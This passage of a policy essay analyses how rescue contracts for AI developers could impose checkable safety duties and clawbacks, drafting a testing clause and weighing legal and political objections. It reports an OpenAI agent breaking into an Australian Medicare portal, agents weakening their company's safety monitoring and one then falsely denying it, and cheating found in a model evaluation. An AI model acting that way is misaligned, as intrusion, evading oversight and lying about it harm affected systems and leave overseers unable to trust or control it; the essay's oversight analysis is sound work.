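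A developer could try to stay under a compute threshold by dividing a run into stages, so the contract should count all the training that goes into a model. A compute threshold also has the same weakness as the chip rule's reliance on floor space, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same compute. If a new method cuts the compute a model needs from 1.5 × 10^26 operations to 7.5 × 10^25, the developer no longer has to give notice of it.

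### Duties that need an auditor

A government office can easily check whether a company has released a model or submitted a test report, but it can't easily tell whether the test was any good. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made the testers more confident that their results were not misleading. An outside test may therefore depend in part on what the developer says about its own model. A contract could require a company officer to certify such answers, which would make a knowing lie a crime.

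An existing voluntary government framework could serve as a starting point. Under it, companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reviewed the framework with officials in August 2026. A contract could make those 30 days compulsory for a company that takes public money.

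A weight-security standard poses a different problem because companies usually break it through neglect that outsiders can't see, such as letting an employee keep access to the weights after changing jobs. The contract could define the standard as a list of controls with numerical limits. For instance, if 40 people could copy the weights at signing, the company might have to give notice before allowing more than 50. An auditor would then check the access logs against the list. Repayment should follow from a missing control rather than a theft, because theft depends on luck and the attacker's skill as well as the company's care.

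Incident reports also depend on records that only the company holds, as the events of 2026 showed.

### Why a limit on misbehavior fails

A limit on how often a model misbehaves seems closest to what the government wants. But the measured rate depends on which tasks the testers choose, and the company cannot know the rate exactly before release.

Suppose the contract allows one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and a tester runs 20,000. A model exactly at the limit would fail twice on average, but by chance it would fail three or more times in about 32% of such tests, and its developer would then appear to owe the government money. A model with twice the allowed failure rate would fail four times on average but would still pass, with two or fewer failures, in about 24% of tests.

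A larger test would reduce these errors, but it would not show that the tasks resembled real use. The model might also behave differently when tested. METR used automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to help judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and the review found many cases of cheating. A failure rate also counts all failures equally, though their consequences may be very different. A limit of one failure in 10,000 runs would allow 100,000 failures over a billion runs, and any one of them could be a break-in at a government agency.

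### The Medicare breach and the reporting clock

According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (models that carry out tasks by using software and websites) by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. The best documented case is a breach of an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

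Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

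If a contract had required a report within 72 hours, the result would have depended on when the clock started.

| Start of the 72-hour clock | Deadline | Delay until the email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| The breach on 19 June | 22 June | 80 days |
| End of a compulsory 30-day review of logs | 22 July | 50 days |
| OpenAI's internal record of 12 August | 15 August | 26 days |

Starting the reporting deadline at the breach would punish a company for failing to report something it did not yet know about. But if the deadline starts only at discovery, a company can gain time by not looking for breaches. Requiring the company to review its logs within 30 days would limit that advantage, and an auditor could check whether it had done so.

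The contract would also have to say where the report goes. OpenAI emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, describing a "security vulnerability". Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, and that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

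The definition of an incident matters just as much. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. If the contract had covered only harm to individuals, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. Defining an incident by the act, such as entering another organization's system without permission, would have avoided that argument.

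OpenAI found this breach itself, which is some evidence that a developer can search its own records at very large scale. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider would have found the breach, since Services Australia apparently did not know about it until it read the email. Requiring repayment for every incident would therefore give the developer a reason to search and publish less. Requiring repayment for late or false reports would not penalize a company for finding problems.

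A developer's logs may be incomplete. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases on 20 October where agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. An auditor would need logs stored where the developer's agents cannot change them.

### The auditors promised for the end of the year

Some developers are due to hire outside auditors even without a repayment condition. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates, but in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal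 standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company that breaks its promise to hire an auditor currently owes nothing. A rescue contract could fairly easily make that failure a trigger for repayment, because it is simple to check whether and when a company hired an auditor. The contract would also need to set a date for the auditor's report and give the government the right to read it. The companies currently choose their own auditors, so an agency that wanted to rely on the findings might insist on approving the choice.

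METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a cooperative company may still withhold evidence from the public. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

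An agency could not demand a billion dollars based on evidence it had never seen. Anthropic's stated concern was about competitors, so giving the government a confidential version would solve much of this problem. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which confidentiality would not change. An auditor can usually establish whether a company ran a test or kept a log. If repayment depends on how dangerous a research result is, the company and the agency may still disagree even when the agency has full access.

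### A duty to test, drafted in full

A duty of outside testing could read as follows, with several terms adapted from the chip rule:

> (a) Prohibition. For ten years from the date of the award, the recipient and its related entities may not make a covered release of a model until an approved tester has run the required tests on it and sent the Secretary a signed report of the results.
>
> (b) Definitions.
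>
> (1) Covered release means giving anyone outside the recipient and its related entities the use of a model or a copy of its weights, or letting a model act on computer systems that belong to others.
>
> (2) Model means an AI model whose training used more than 10^25 operations. It excludes a recorded model unless the recipient or a related entity has made a material change to it.
>
> (3) Recorded model means a model that the required agreement lists, with its training compute and safeguards, or on which an approved tester has since reported under paragraph (a).
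>
> (4) Material change means the removal of a recorded safeguard, or further training that in total uses more than 5 percent of the recorded training compute.
>
> (5) Related entity means any entity that controls the recipient, that the recipient controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through others.
>
> (6) Approved tester means an organization that the Secretary has approved and in which neither the recipient nor a related entity has a financial interest.
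>
> (7) Required tests means the tests in Annex 1.
>
> (8) Knowingly has the meaning given in 15 CFR 231.106.
>
> (c) Notice. At least 30 days before a covered release, the recipient shall send the Secretary a notice that identifies the model, its training compute, its safeguards and the approved tester. The chief executive officer shall certify that the notice is accurate and complete.
>
> (d) Exceptions. Paragraphs (a) and (c) do not apply to access that an approved tester needs for its work, or to an urgent repair of a security flaw that the recipient reports within three business days.
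>
> (e) Records. The recipient shall store logs of all training and releases where its models cannot alter them, and shall give an outside auditor full access.
>
> (f) Recovery. If the Secretary makes a final finding that a release violated paragraph (a) or (c), the recipient owes the share of the award that the required agreement sets for that violation. It owes nothing if it did not act knowingly, ended the release within five business days of discovering the violation, and reported it to the Secretary.
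>
> (g) Updates. The Secretary may change Annex 1 after public notice and comment. A change applies only to notices that the recipient sends at least 90 days after publication.

Unlike the chip rule, the clause makes a missing notice a ground for repayment in itself. Otherwise, a company could skip the notice and lose nothing if its test report was in order.

### A breach, a mistake and an evasion

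Suppose a recipient trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it the next week, without filing a notice or testing it. The Secretary can see the release on the company's website and check the department's files for the notice and test results. Repayment does not require proof that the model hurt anyone. If the company claimed that it had only adjusted a recorded model, the Secretary could use the training logs to disprove this, and the company would owe the money.

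A company could exceed the 5% allowance by honest mistake. Suppose it has a recorded model that took 10^26 operations to train, and it improves the model in three rounds that use 2%, 2% and 1.5% of that figure. Its engineers compare each round separately with the 5% limit and see no problem. But under the clause the rounds count together, so the third brings the total to 5.5%, and the company should have sent the new version for testing. A month later, an internal check finds the error. The company goes back to an earlier version that was within the limit, reports what happened and owes nothing. If an engineer had warned the managers about the total and they had told her to stop counting, the company would have acted knowingly and would owe the agreed share.

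Under the Expansion Clawback, a company that made a similar error about a cleanroom would owe its whole award unless it could get a mitigation agreement. The AI clause can be more lenient because a company can withdraw a hosted model in a day. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies, so the five-day escape would be of little use to it.

A recipient might try to evade the AI clause by giving an untested model to a joint venture in which it owns 60%, and having the venture release the model under its own name. Because the clause defines related entities by control, the venture is a related entity and its release is a violation. An 80% ownership test like the one in the expansion ban would not cover the venture. If the recipient reduced its stake until it no longer controlled the venture, the venture would become an outsider, and giving it the model would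 itself be a covered release. In both cases the government would collect from the recipient, because the venture never signed the agreement.

One remaining way around the clause is for an independent venture to buy ordinary access to a tested model and train its own model on the answers. The recipient would not have released anything untested, and the venture would have no contract with the government. The government could address this only with an industry-wide rule.

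The Medicare breach tests the definition of a covered release. The agent was internal, so a duty that applied only to products would not have covered it, but the clause does because OpenAI let the agent act on other people's systems. However, developers also let unfinished models use the internet during ordinary research, and no tester could examine every new version first. Companies would probably ask to exempt research runs, as chipmakers asked to exempt routine equipment. A narrower exemption for runs on closed copies of websites would preserve most of the protection but make training less realistic.

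### Ten years is a long time in AI

The chip rule allows for changes in technology during its ten-year term. Reviews of the legacy category take place every two years until eight years after the last award, but they can only relax the rule. The Secretary can use separate powers to tighten it by naming more chips as critical to national security or more technologies as sensitive.

AI moves much faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 102-fold in two years (24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.67 doublings, and 2^6.67 ≈ 102).

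| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.67 | About 3 times |
| One year | 3.33 | About 10 times |
| Two years | 6.67 | About 100 times |

The pace of growth seems more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though one kind of systematic error could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the same 10% margin applies to the November figure, growth over two years would be between 67-fold and 170-fold.

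A hundredfold increase in task length does not make a model a hundred times more capable or dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend may also slow down. If it continued for the full ten years, task length would grow about ten billion times, which is a reason not to extrapolate that far. Even so, a test written into a contract in 2027 may be far too easy by 2029.

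Some obligations would become outdated faster than others. A ban on licensing model weights to a Chinese company and a deadline for reporting a security breach would mean much the same in 2036. A compute threshold would become less effective as training methods improved. Safety tests would need replacing most often, and security controls would have to keep up with attackers who use AI.

Under fixed rules, the company knows what it is accepting, its lenders can price the risk, and a later official cannot invent a new duty to punish it. An open-ended power to update the rules would take away much of that certainty. A healthy company might refuse the money, and one that needs rescue might sign anything and dispute the terms later. Officials could also use the power to weaken a duty, as the Commerce Department did when it agreed with Intel to redefine project completion.

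Updating also takes time. The Commerce Department took six months to go from its proposed guardrails rule to the final one, and at the current pace, task length would triple in that time. A power to update would therefore work best for details that officials can change often and within limits. The contract could fix the duty to test, its ten-year term and the most that the company must spend on tests each year, and leave the list of tests to an annex that the Secretary reviews every six months. It could also forbid any update that removes a test without adding one at least as demanding. The clause's 90 days' notice would protect a company that was already preparing a release.

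It would be unwise for a contract to tie the updates automatically to METR's measure, because METR may soon be unable to produce it. The full title of its November study says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Whether checkable duties miss the main risks

A company could meet every checkable duty and still build a dangerous model. It could give notice of the training run, keep the weights secure, hire an approved tester and report each incident on time, yet the model might still deceive its users or help an attacker in a way nobody had thought to test. The limit on misbehavior came closest to addressing this risk, but it was the one that failed. Critics could add that the duties might do harm if a company moved its best safety researchers from open problems to paperwork, or if the public took a signed report as proof of safety.

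Notice and testing before release are meant to give people outside the company information while they can still use it, not to measure danger. The chip rule likewise limits floor space without measuring how much a Chinese plant harms national security. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach in August, Services Australia could have closed the hole weeks earlier, even though no one had measured how often the agent broke into websites. A misbehavior rate could also be useful without triggering repayment. A bad result might oblige the company to let the auditor investigate, so a false alarm would take up some time rather than cost the company a billion dollars.

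This reply is persuasive for risks that give some warning, but it depends on someone acting on the warning. The drafted clause requires a test report and 30 days' notice. It does not require the model to pass the tests, because a pass mark would bring back the problems of the misbehavior limit. A developer could report alarming results to the Secretary, wait 30 days and release the model without owing anything. To prevent that, the government would need the power to stop a release, which is a different remedy from taking its money back.

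## Who could impose such conditions on AI companies, and the objections

Congress could write safety obligations into the law that provides the money, as it did with the CHIPS Act guardrails, or an agency with broad spending authority could negotiate them with each company. Negotiating contracts is faster, but the agency and the company can later agree to drop the terms, as the Commerce Department and Intel did. In either case, the Constitution limits conditions that control a recipient's speech. Several groups that have studied a rescue of AI companies oppose one on any terms.

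### A law or a negotiated contract

The U.S. Code requires every recipient to accept the guardrails' ten-year limit on expansion by the date of its award, so Commerce Department officials cannot leave it out to close a deal. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that a project serves the country's economic and national security interests, and must notify Congress at least 15 days before committing to a grant of more than $10 million. Federal investment in one project cannot exceed $3 billion unless the President certifies that a larger sum is necessary. If an AI law had the same ceiling, a $10 billion rescue would need the President's certification.

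A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Additional authorities*, lets the Secretary negotiate agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". The department used this power to extend the Technology Clawback to related companies. An agency with a similar power could write a model-testing requirement into a rescue contract within days.

Congress would struggle to write safety terms during a fast-moving bailout. In The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (2026), Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project call the rescue of depositors at Silicon Valley Bank almost certainly the fastest major federal bailout in history. To attach safety terms to a rescue that fast, Congress would have to pass them beforehand, as a standing rule for any agency that gives money or guarantees to an AI developer. Officials would then negotiate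 only the amount and the details, which is roughly how the CHIPS Act divides the work between Congress and the agency.

Congress could also impose the duties on every developer without paying anyone. The main reason to attach them to funding instead is political, since chipmakers accepted the guardrails while business groups were fighting a general rule on investment in China.

### What the Commerce Department could do today

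The department could probably add some safety terms to an AI company's chip award, but it could not use the chip incentives to rescue an AI developer. That money can go only to facilities and equipment in the United States for making, testing, packaging or researching chips or the materials and machines used to make them. A developer might get money to open a laboratory to design its own chips, but it could not get money to rent computing power or pay its debts. The last year of appropriations for these incentives has also ended.

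Suppose the department still had $200 million for a developer's chip laboratory. It could easily require the developer to protect the chip designs from theft. It is more doubtful that the department could require the developer to test its chatbots before release, because the Secretary can set terms only in carrying out the department's responsibilities "under this chapter", and the chapter is about semiconductors.

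The department could reply that the Act repeatedly refers to national security. When reviewing an application, the Secretary may consider whether the company has responded to security needs set by the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. If those agencies had asked developers to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks, Commerce could favor applicants that had done so. But this is a factor in choosing recipients, and it gives little support for imposing a ten-year duty that covers products the award did not pay for.

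The child care and profit-sharing terms had firmer support in the Act than conditions on AI models would have. Applicants must make commitments to "worker and community investment", which arguably includes child care, and the Secretary may require payments to the department as a condition of support, which fits profit sharing. Congress wrote nothing comparable about AI models, so the two terms don't prove that the department can ask for almost anything.

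A company that wanted the money might sign anyway and raise the objection only when the department demanded repayment. The exemption from ordinary judicial review covers only the expansion provisions, so it would not help the department then. The department might not learn whether its safety term was valid until it tried to enforce the term.

### The constitutional limit on funding conditions

Congress cannot attach every condition it likes to public funding. The Supreme Court set out the limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). A 2003 law funded private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but it barred them from using the money to promote prostitution and required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several American organizations that wanted to stay neutral challenged the policy requirement. They feared that taking a position might alienate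 some host governments, make it harder to work with prostitutes, and force them to censor discussions they paid for with their own money.

The Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress can specify which activities it wants to subsidize, but cannot use its money to regulate speech outside the program. Two earlier cases illustrate the difference:

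- In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Court upheld rules that kept abortion out of projects funded by federal family planning grants. A clinic could still advocate abortion through separate programs.
- In *FCC v. League of Women Voters*, the Court struck down a ban on editorials by noncommercial broadcasters that received federal money, because the ban included editorials they paid for privately.

The required policy resembled the ban on editorials. An organization that professes a belief when it spends federal money cannot then contradict it "on its own time and dime". Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear", since Congress could define almost any program broadly enough to include the disputed condition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013), the government has wide latitude over the message inside a federal program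 but no control over speech outside it.

The limit on chip plants in China avoids this problem because building a factory is not speech. The table shows how the decision would apply to four hypothetical conditions on an AI company.

| Condition | Does it reach beyond the funded program? | Does it control speech? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the models trained in a data center that the award paid for | No | Very little | Valid |
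| Test every model before release | Yes | Only if releasing a model counts as speech | Probably valid |
| Make a chatbot for a federal health program give official advice | No | Yes | Valid |
| Make all the company's models endorse the government's position on a public controversy | Yes | Yes | Invalid |

A duty to test mostly regulates conduct. The developer has to hire a tester and submit a report, but it can still say whatever it likes about AI policy. It could object that the report forces it to speak, or that a model is a form of expression and having to wait for a test restrains that expression. The 2013 decision doesn't settle either point, because it concerned a statement of belief, not a factual report or a product.

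The duty would be legally safest if it applied only to models trained with public support. But then the developer could train its most dangerous model in another data center and skip the test. In a rescue, the government could argue that its money keeps the whole company running, so every model is part of the program. That argument is more plausible for a rescue than for a subsidized building, but it relies on the sort of broad definition that Roberts warned about.

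A condition on a model's answers carries much more legal risk. The 2013 decision did not address whether those answers are protected speech. If courts treat them as such, a requirement to endorse an official position would closely resemble the required policy against prostitution. A ban on certain answers might fare better if the company could offer a separate version of the model at its own expense, as the clinics in *Rust* could run separate programs.

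The government had offered the HIV groups a similar way out by letting them work with affiliates that did not share the policy. The Court rejected this because a truly separate affiliate could not express a group's own beliefs, and one closely identified with the group would make it look hypocritical.

A rule requiring a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent would control what the model says, but it would not make the developer adopt an opinion on a public issue. The government would have a much stronger argument for that rule than for one about political answers, though the 2013 decision does not directly settle whether the government could impose it.

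Companies that dislike a condition are usually told that they can decline the money, but a company days away from insolvency can hardly do so. As Roberts described it, the dissent would have limited funding conditions only when they were irrelevant to the program or the recipient could not refuse the offer. A rescued developer might therefore have an argument against a condition even under the dissent's narrower view.

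### AI Now's automatic clawbacks

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has proposed a stricter kind of clawback in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*. It first asks the federal government to repeal or reduce subsidies for AI companies and data center developers. It then proposes conditions on all existing federal support for data centers, and adds that nobody should use these conditions to justify more funding.

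Every form of support, including tax breaks, loan guarantees and faster permits, would carry an automatic clawback in proportion to the breach. The government would verify compliance with independent data rather than accept a company's own statements as proof. For example, it could use unemployment insurance wage records to check claims about jobs, or audited utility invoices to check whether other customers were paying a data center's costs. Repeated breaches would end the support, trigger repayment with interest and bar the company from future aid.

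If a company receives $500 million for promising 1,000 jobs and wage records show only 800, a strictly proportional clawback would take back 20%, or $100 million, without an official having to decide whether to act. Many state job subsidies have had neither an automatic penalty nor an independent check on job numbers. AI Now would also apply its limits to the parent company and all its subsidiaries and joint ventures together, so a company could not avoid them by moving a project to a new entity.

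AI Now presents the Technology Clawback as a strong example, quoting the rule's provision for recovery of "up to the full amount" of an award. The clawback is a good precedent for writing a repayment remedy into a binding rule, but a poor one for the mechanism AI Now wants, because repayment is not automatic and, for a recipient's own breach, not proportional.

The proposal covers subjects such as electricity costs, diesel generators, union rights and executive pay, but does not mention model testing. Applying the mechanism to safety would be harder. Employers already file wage records for another purpose, so checking job numbers takes little extra work. No comparable record shows whether a developer tested a model properly, so an auditor would have to create one.

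There is also no obvious share of the support that a company should repay for skipping a test, so the contract would need a schedule of graduated repayments. Repayment could be nearly automatic for a missing notice, but a dispute about the quality of a test would still need a hearing.

A legislator who would vote against a plain bailout might accept one with safety terms. If officials then never enforced the terms, the clawback would have helped the company get its money without improving safety. AI Now's refusal to let conditions justify new money addresses this danger. Conditions carry less of this risk when Congress has already decided to give the support than when they are offered as a reason to give it.

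### The case against any rescue

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, would let a failing AI company go bankrupt. Matthew Scherer, a fellow there, explained why in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026). Banks hold the deposits people use to pay their bills, and they lend to businesses that need to meet payroll. If they stop lending, the economy stops functioning. Technology companies do none of this, so Scherer thinks even Nvidia or Alphabet could go through an ordinary bankruptcy.

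Scherer would spend public money on people further from the boom. If data centers closed, for example, households might have to pay for the power lines that utilities had built for the centers. For failing financial firms, he would first use the Dodd-Frank Act's procedure for winding them down. If that were not enough, he suggests a "speed bankruptcy" that wipes out shareholders and makes bondholders the new owners overnight. He also doubts that AI will earn back what companies are spending on it, but his argument for bankruptcy does not depend on this.

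Scherer separates overt bailouts from covert ones, a distinction he credits to the law professor Cheryl Block. In a covert bailout, regulators might let a large company buy a struggling competitor in a merger they would normally block, or the Pentagon might buy data centers that were losing value. Scherer believes the industry turned to covert support after the public reaction to OpenAI's remarks about a backstop.

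If he is right, a clawback could miss much of the help AI companies receive. The government pays out nothing when it approves a merger, so it has nothing to take back. When it buys something from a company, it gets something in return for its money, so demanding full repayment later is harder to justify. Regulators could attach safety terms to a merger or a purchase, but they would need a remedy other than a clawback.

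Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis also make a political case. They cite a Pew poll in which 47% of respondents wrongly believed that the 2008 bank bailout began under President Obama, and they argue that Wall Street and the crypto industry both financed the Democrats' opponents after Democratic administrations had helped them. They also point out that bankruptcy removes the shareholders but leaves the data centers and intellectual property in place. House progressives urged their colleagues in October to reject federal bailouts for AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* (2026).

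One reply is that a crash would spread. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator expects it to bring mass bankruptcies, shortages and job losses far beyond the technology industry, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. But fear of a wider crisis would not necessarily lead the government to rescue AI developers. New Consensus, a policy group, also expects losses to spread to the banking system, yet it opposes using public borrowing to save speculators. If banks and utilities would spread the damage, the government could support them directly.

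The better reply is that bankruptcy could make a developer's models less safe. Someone has to sell the assets for as much as possible, and the model weights may be among the most valuable. The highest bidder may have worse security, and the people who know the model's faults may already have left. A rescue could keep the model and its staff together and bind the company to safety obligations.

But the government could get much of that protection more cheaply by buying the weights itself or requiring any buyer to accept the same duties on security and testing. Opponents of a rescue can propose this instead, as long as someone has planned the sale before the company fails.

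In a crisis, officials may break even a firm promise not to rescue anyone. Hendrix (2026) reports in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* that Ramzanali sees a crash as an opportunity to reform the sector and wants policymakers to prepare for it in advance. By the same logic, Congress could oppose a rescue and still decide now what terms would apply if officials approved one. Opponents could object that ready-made terms would make a rescue easier to approve. There is no evidence from AI rescues on whether this risk would outweigh the benefit of having terms ready, so the choice depends on how likely one thinks officials are to refuse a rescue.

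### Public shares in place of conditions

Supporters of public ownership want citizens to share in the profits from AI. According to a hostile column by Hightower (2026), *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout*, Altman has pushed for a "public wealth fund" that would make citizens investment partners, and Trump has said that buying into technology booms would "make them rich". The reported plan for leading AI companies to give up 5% of their equity is a similar idea.

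Shares have a practical advantage over a clawback because they gain value if the company does well, without the government having to detect a breach or demand payment. In a rescue, the government would also buy the shares when they were cheap, so taxpayers would receive part of any recovery their money made possible.

A government that owns shares in an AI company profits from whatever makes the company money, whether or not it is safe. If the company earns $2 billion by releasing a model early, a 10% stake gains roughly $200 million. If the company then pays the government a $1 billion penalty, the stake loses about $100 million, so the government nets only about $900 million from the penalty. Ownership therefore gives officials a small financial reason to tolerate the early release.

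Supporters could respond by proposing a special share that lets the government veto the release of an untested model. Ordinary shares may not give the government this power, as the Intel deal shows. A veto would protect the public better than a clawback because it would stop the release instead of taking money back afterwards. However, Congress could create the same veto by law without buying shares.

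Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis reject shares for another reason. They do not want the public to own part of an industry they regard as untrustworthy in exchange for saving the billionaires who built it.

### The free-market objection to both

Free-market critics oppose both subsidies and public shareholdings. *Trump Slammed Biden's $52 Billion CHIPS Act*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that early CHIPS grants went largely to factories that companies would have built anyway or to projects of doubtful value. It says the Intel share deal may be worse, because it released the company from public obligations and exposed taxpayers to a shareholder's risks. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) argues that government stakes in AI companies would concentrate even more power in Washington instead of leaving economic decisions to the market.

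The strength of this view is that investors would bear the losses on their own bets. But a developer close to insolvency could not pay for all the harm its models might do, so leaving it alone does not protect outsiders.

A free-market critic can accept this point and still oppose public money, because a safety law for all developers would address the harm without a subsidy and would also cover companies that never need help. This argument is hard to answer if Congress can pass such a law. If it cannot, and the money is going out anyway, rejecting conditions would mean that taxpayers pay and get no safety obligations in return. Even Reason faults the Intel share deal for giving up the government's option to reclaim the company's grant, though it doubts that officials would have used it.

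### Repayment threats for unrelated ends

A clawback gives officials a hold over a company for years, and they might use it to get something unrelated to the contract. An official might be able to stop a developer from criticizing the administration just by mentioning that the department was considering a review, without demanding repayment. The Commerce Department put similar pressure on Intel over the share deal and on Harvard over its patents.

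Vague duties make this kind of pressure easier. An official could accuse almost any developer of failing to test its models "adequately", but could not as easily make a false claim that a developer failed to send a required notice. A very large award increases the pressure, because even a weak accusation would worry the company's lenders.

Some features of the CHIPS Act would help hide such a threat. The U.S. Code keeps the information that recipients submit out of public view, with exceptions such as legal proceedings. The Secretary must tell Congress within 60 days of finding a breach of the expansion ban, but a threat made before any finding might leave no public trace. If an AI safety law also copied the exemption from judicial review, a developer would lose one of its best defenses against a bad-faith demand.

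Automatic clawbacks would reduce the danger, because officials cannot bargain with a repayment they have no power to waive. Congress could also require an agency to publish every review it opens and let an independent auditor decide whether a breach occurred. But officials would lose some freedom to strike useful bargains, such as accepting an outside monitor in place of a payment that would ruin the company.

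### The rulings on Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how courts have handled a related problem. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused that term on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. This account comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

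The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked one. According to MeriTalk, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*.

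On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

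On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defense bill that would forbid the Pentagon to designate a domestic company for declining contract terms.

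Neither ruling concerns a condition on public support, because the Pentagon was a customer and was not trying to recover a grant. The rulings therefore leave open whether an agency may require safety tests in return for money or demand repayment when a company skips them.

They do suggest how courts might treat a clawback that officials used as punishment. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, a company could defeat a demand by proving that officials were retaliating for its criticism. The appeals court's reasoning suggests that this would be difficult whenever officials can point to a contract term. Officials can always do so with a clawback, because the demand starts from an alleged breach. A developer that had filed one report late would have to show that its criticism was the real reason for the demand, perhaps by finding other companies that filed late but received no demand from the agency.

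The wording of the two laws also mattered. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied. An AI statute that allowed recovery whenever a developer "presents a risk" would be open to the same broad reading as the 2018 law. A list of forbidden acts would give officials less discretion.

A company that needs the money may not be able to wait for a court. Judge Lin ruled 177 days after Hegseth's determination, and appeals in both cases could take years. The appeals court also accepted that, in an urgent case, the government can act first and hear the company afterwards. An agency could use that reasoning to defend suspending payments before a rescued developer had answered the accusation. The Commerce Department already has that power under the guardrails rule.

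In this dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use a model. If Congress gave officials a right to reclaim billions of dollars from AI developers, some officials might use it to make a developer weaken its safeguards. A statutory ban on granting waivers in exchange for weaker safeguards would block the most obvious form of this abuse.
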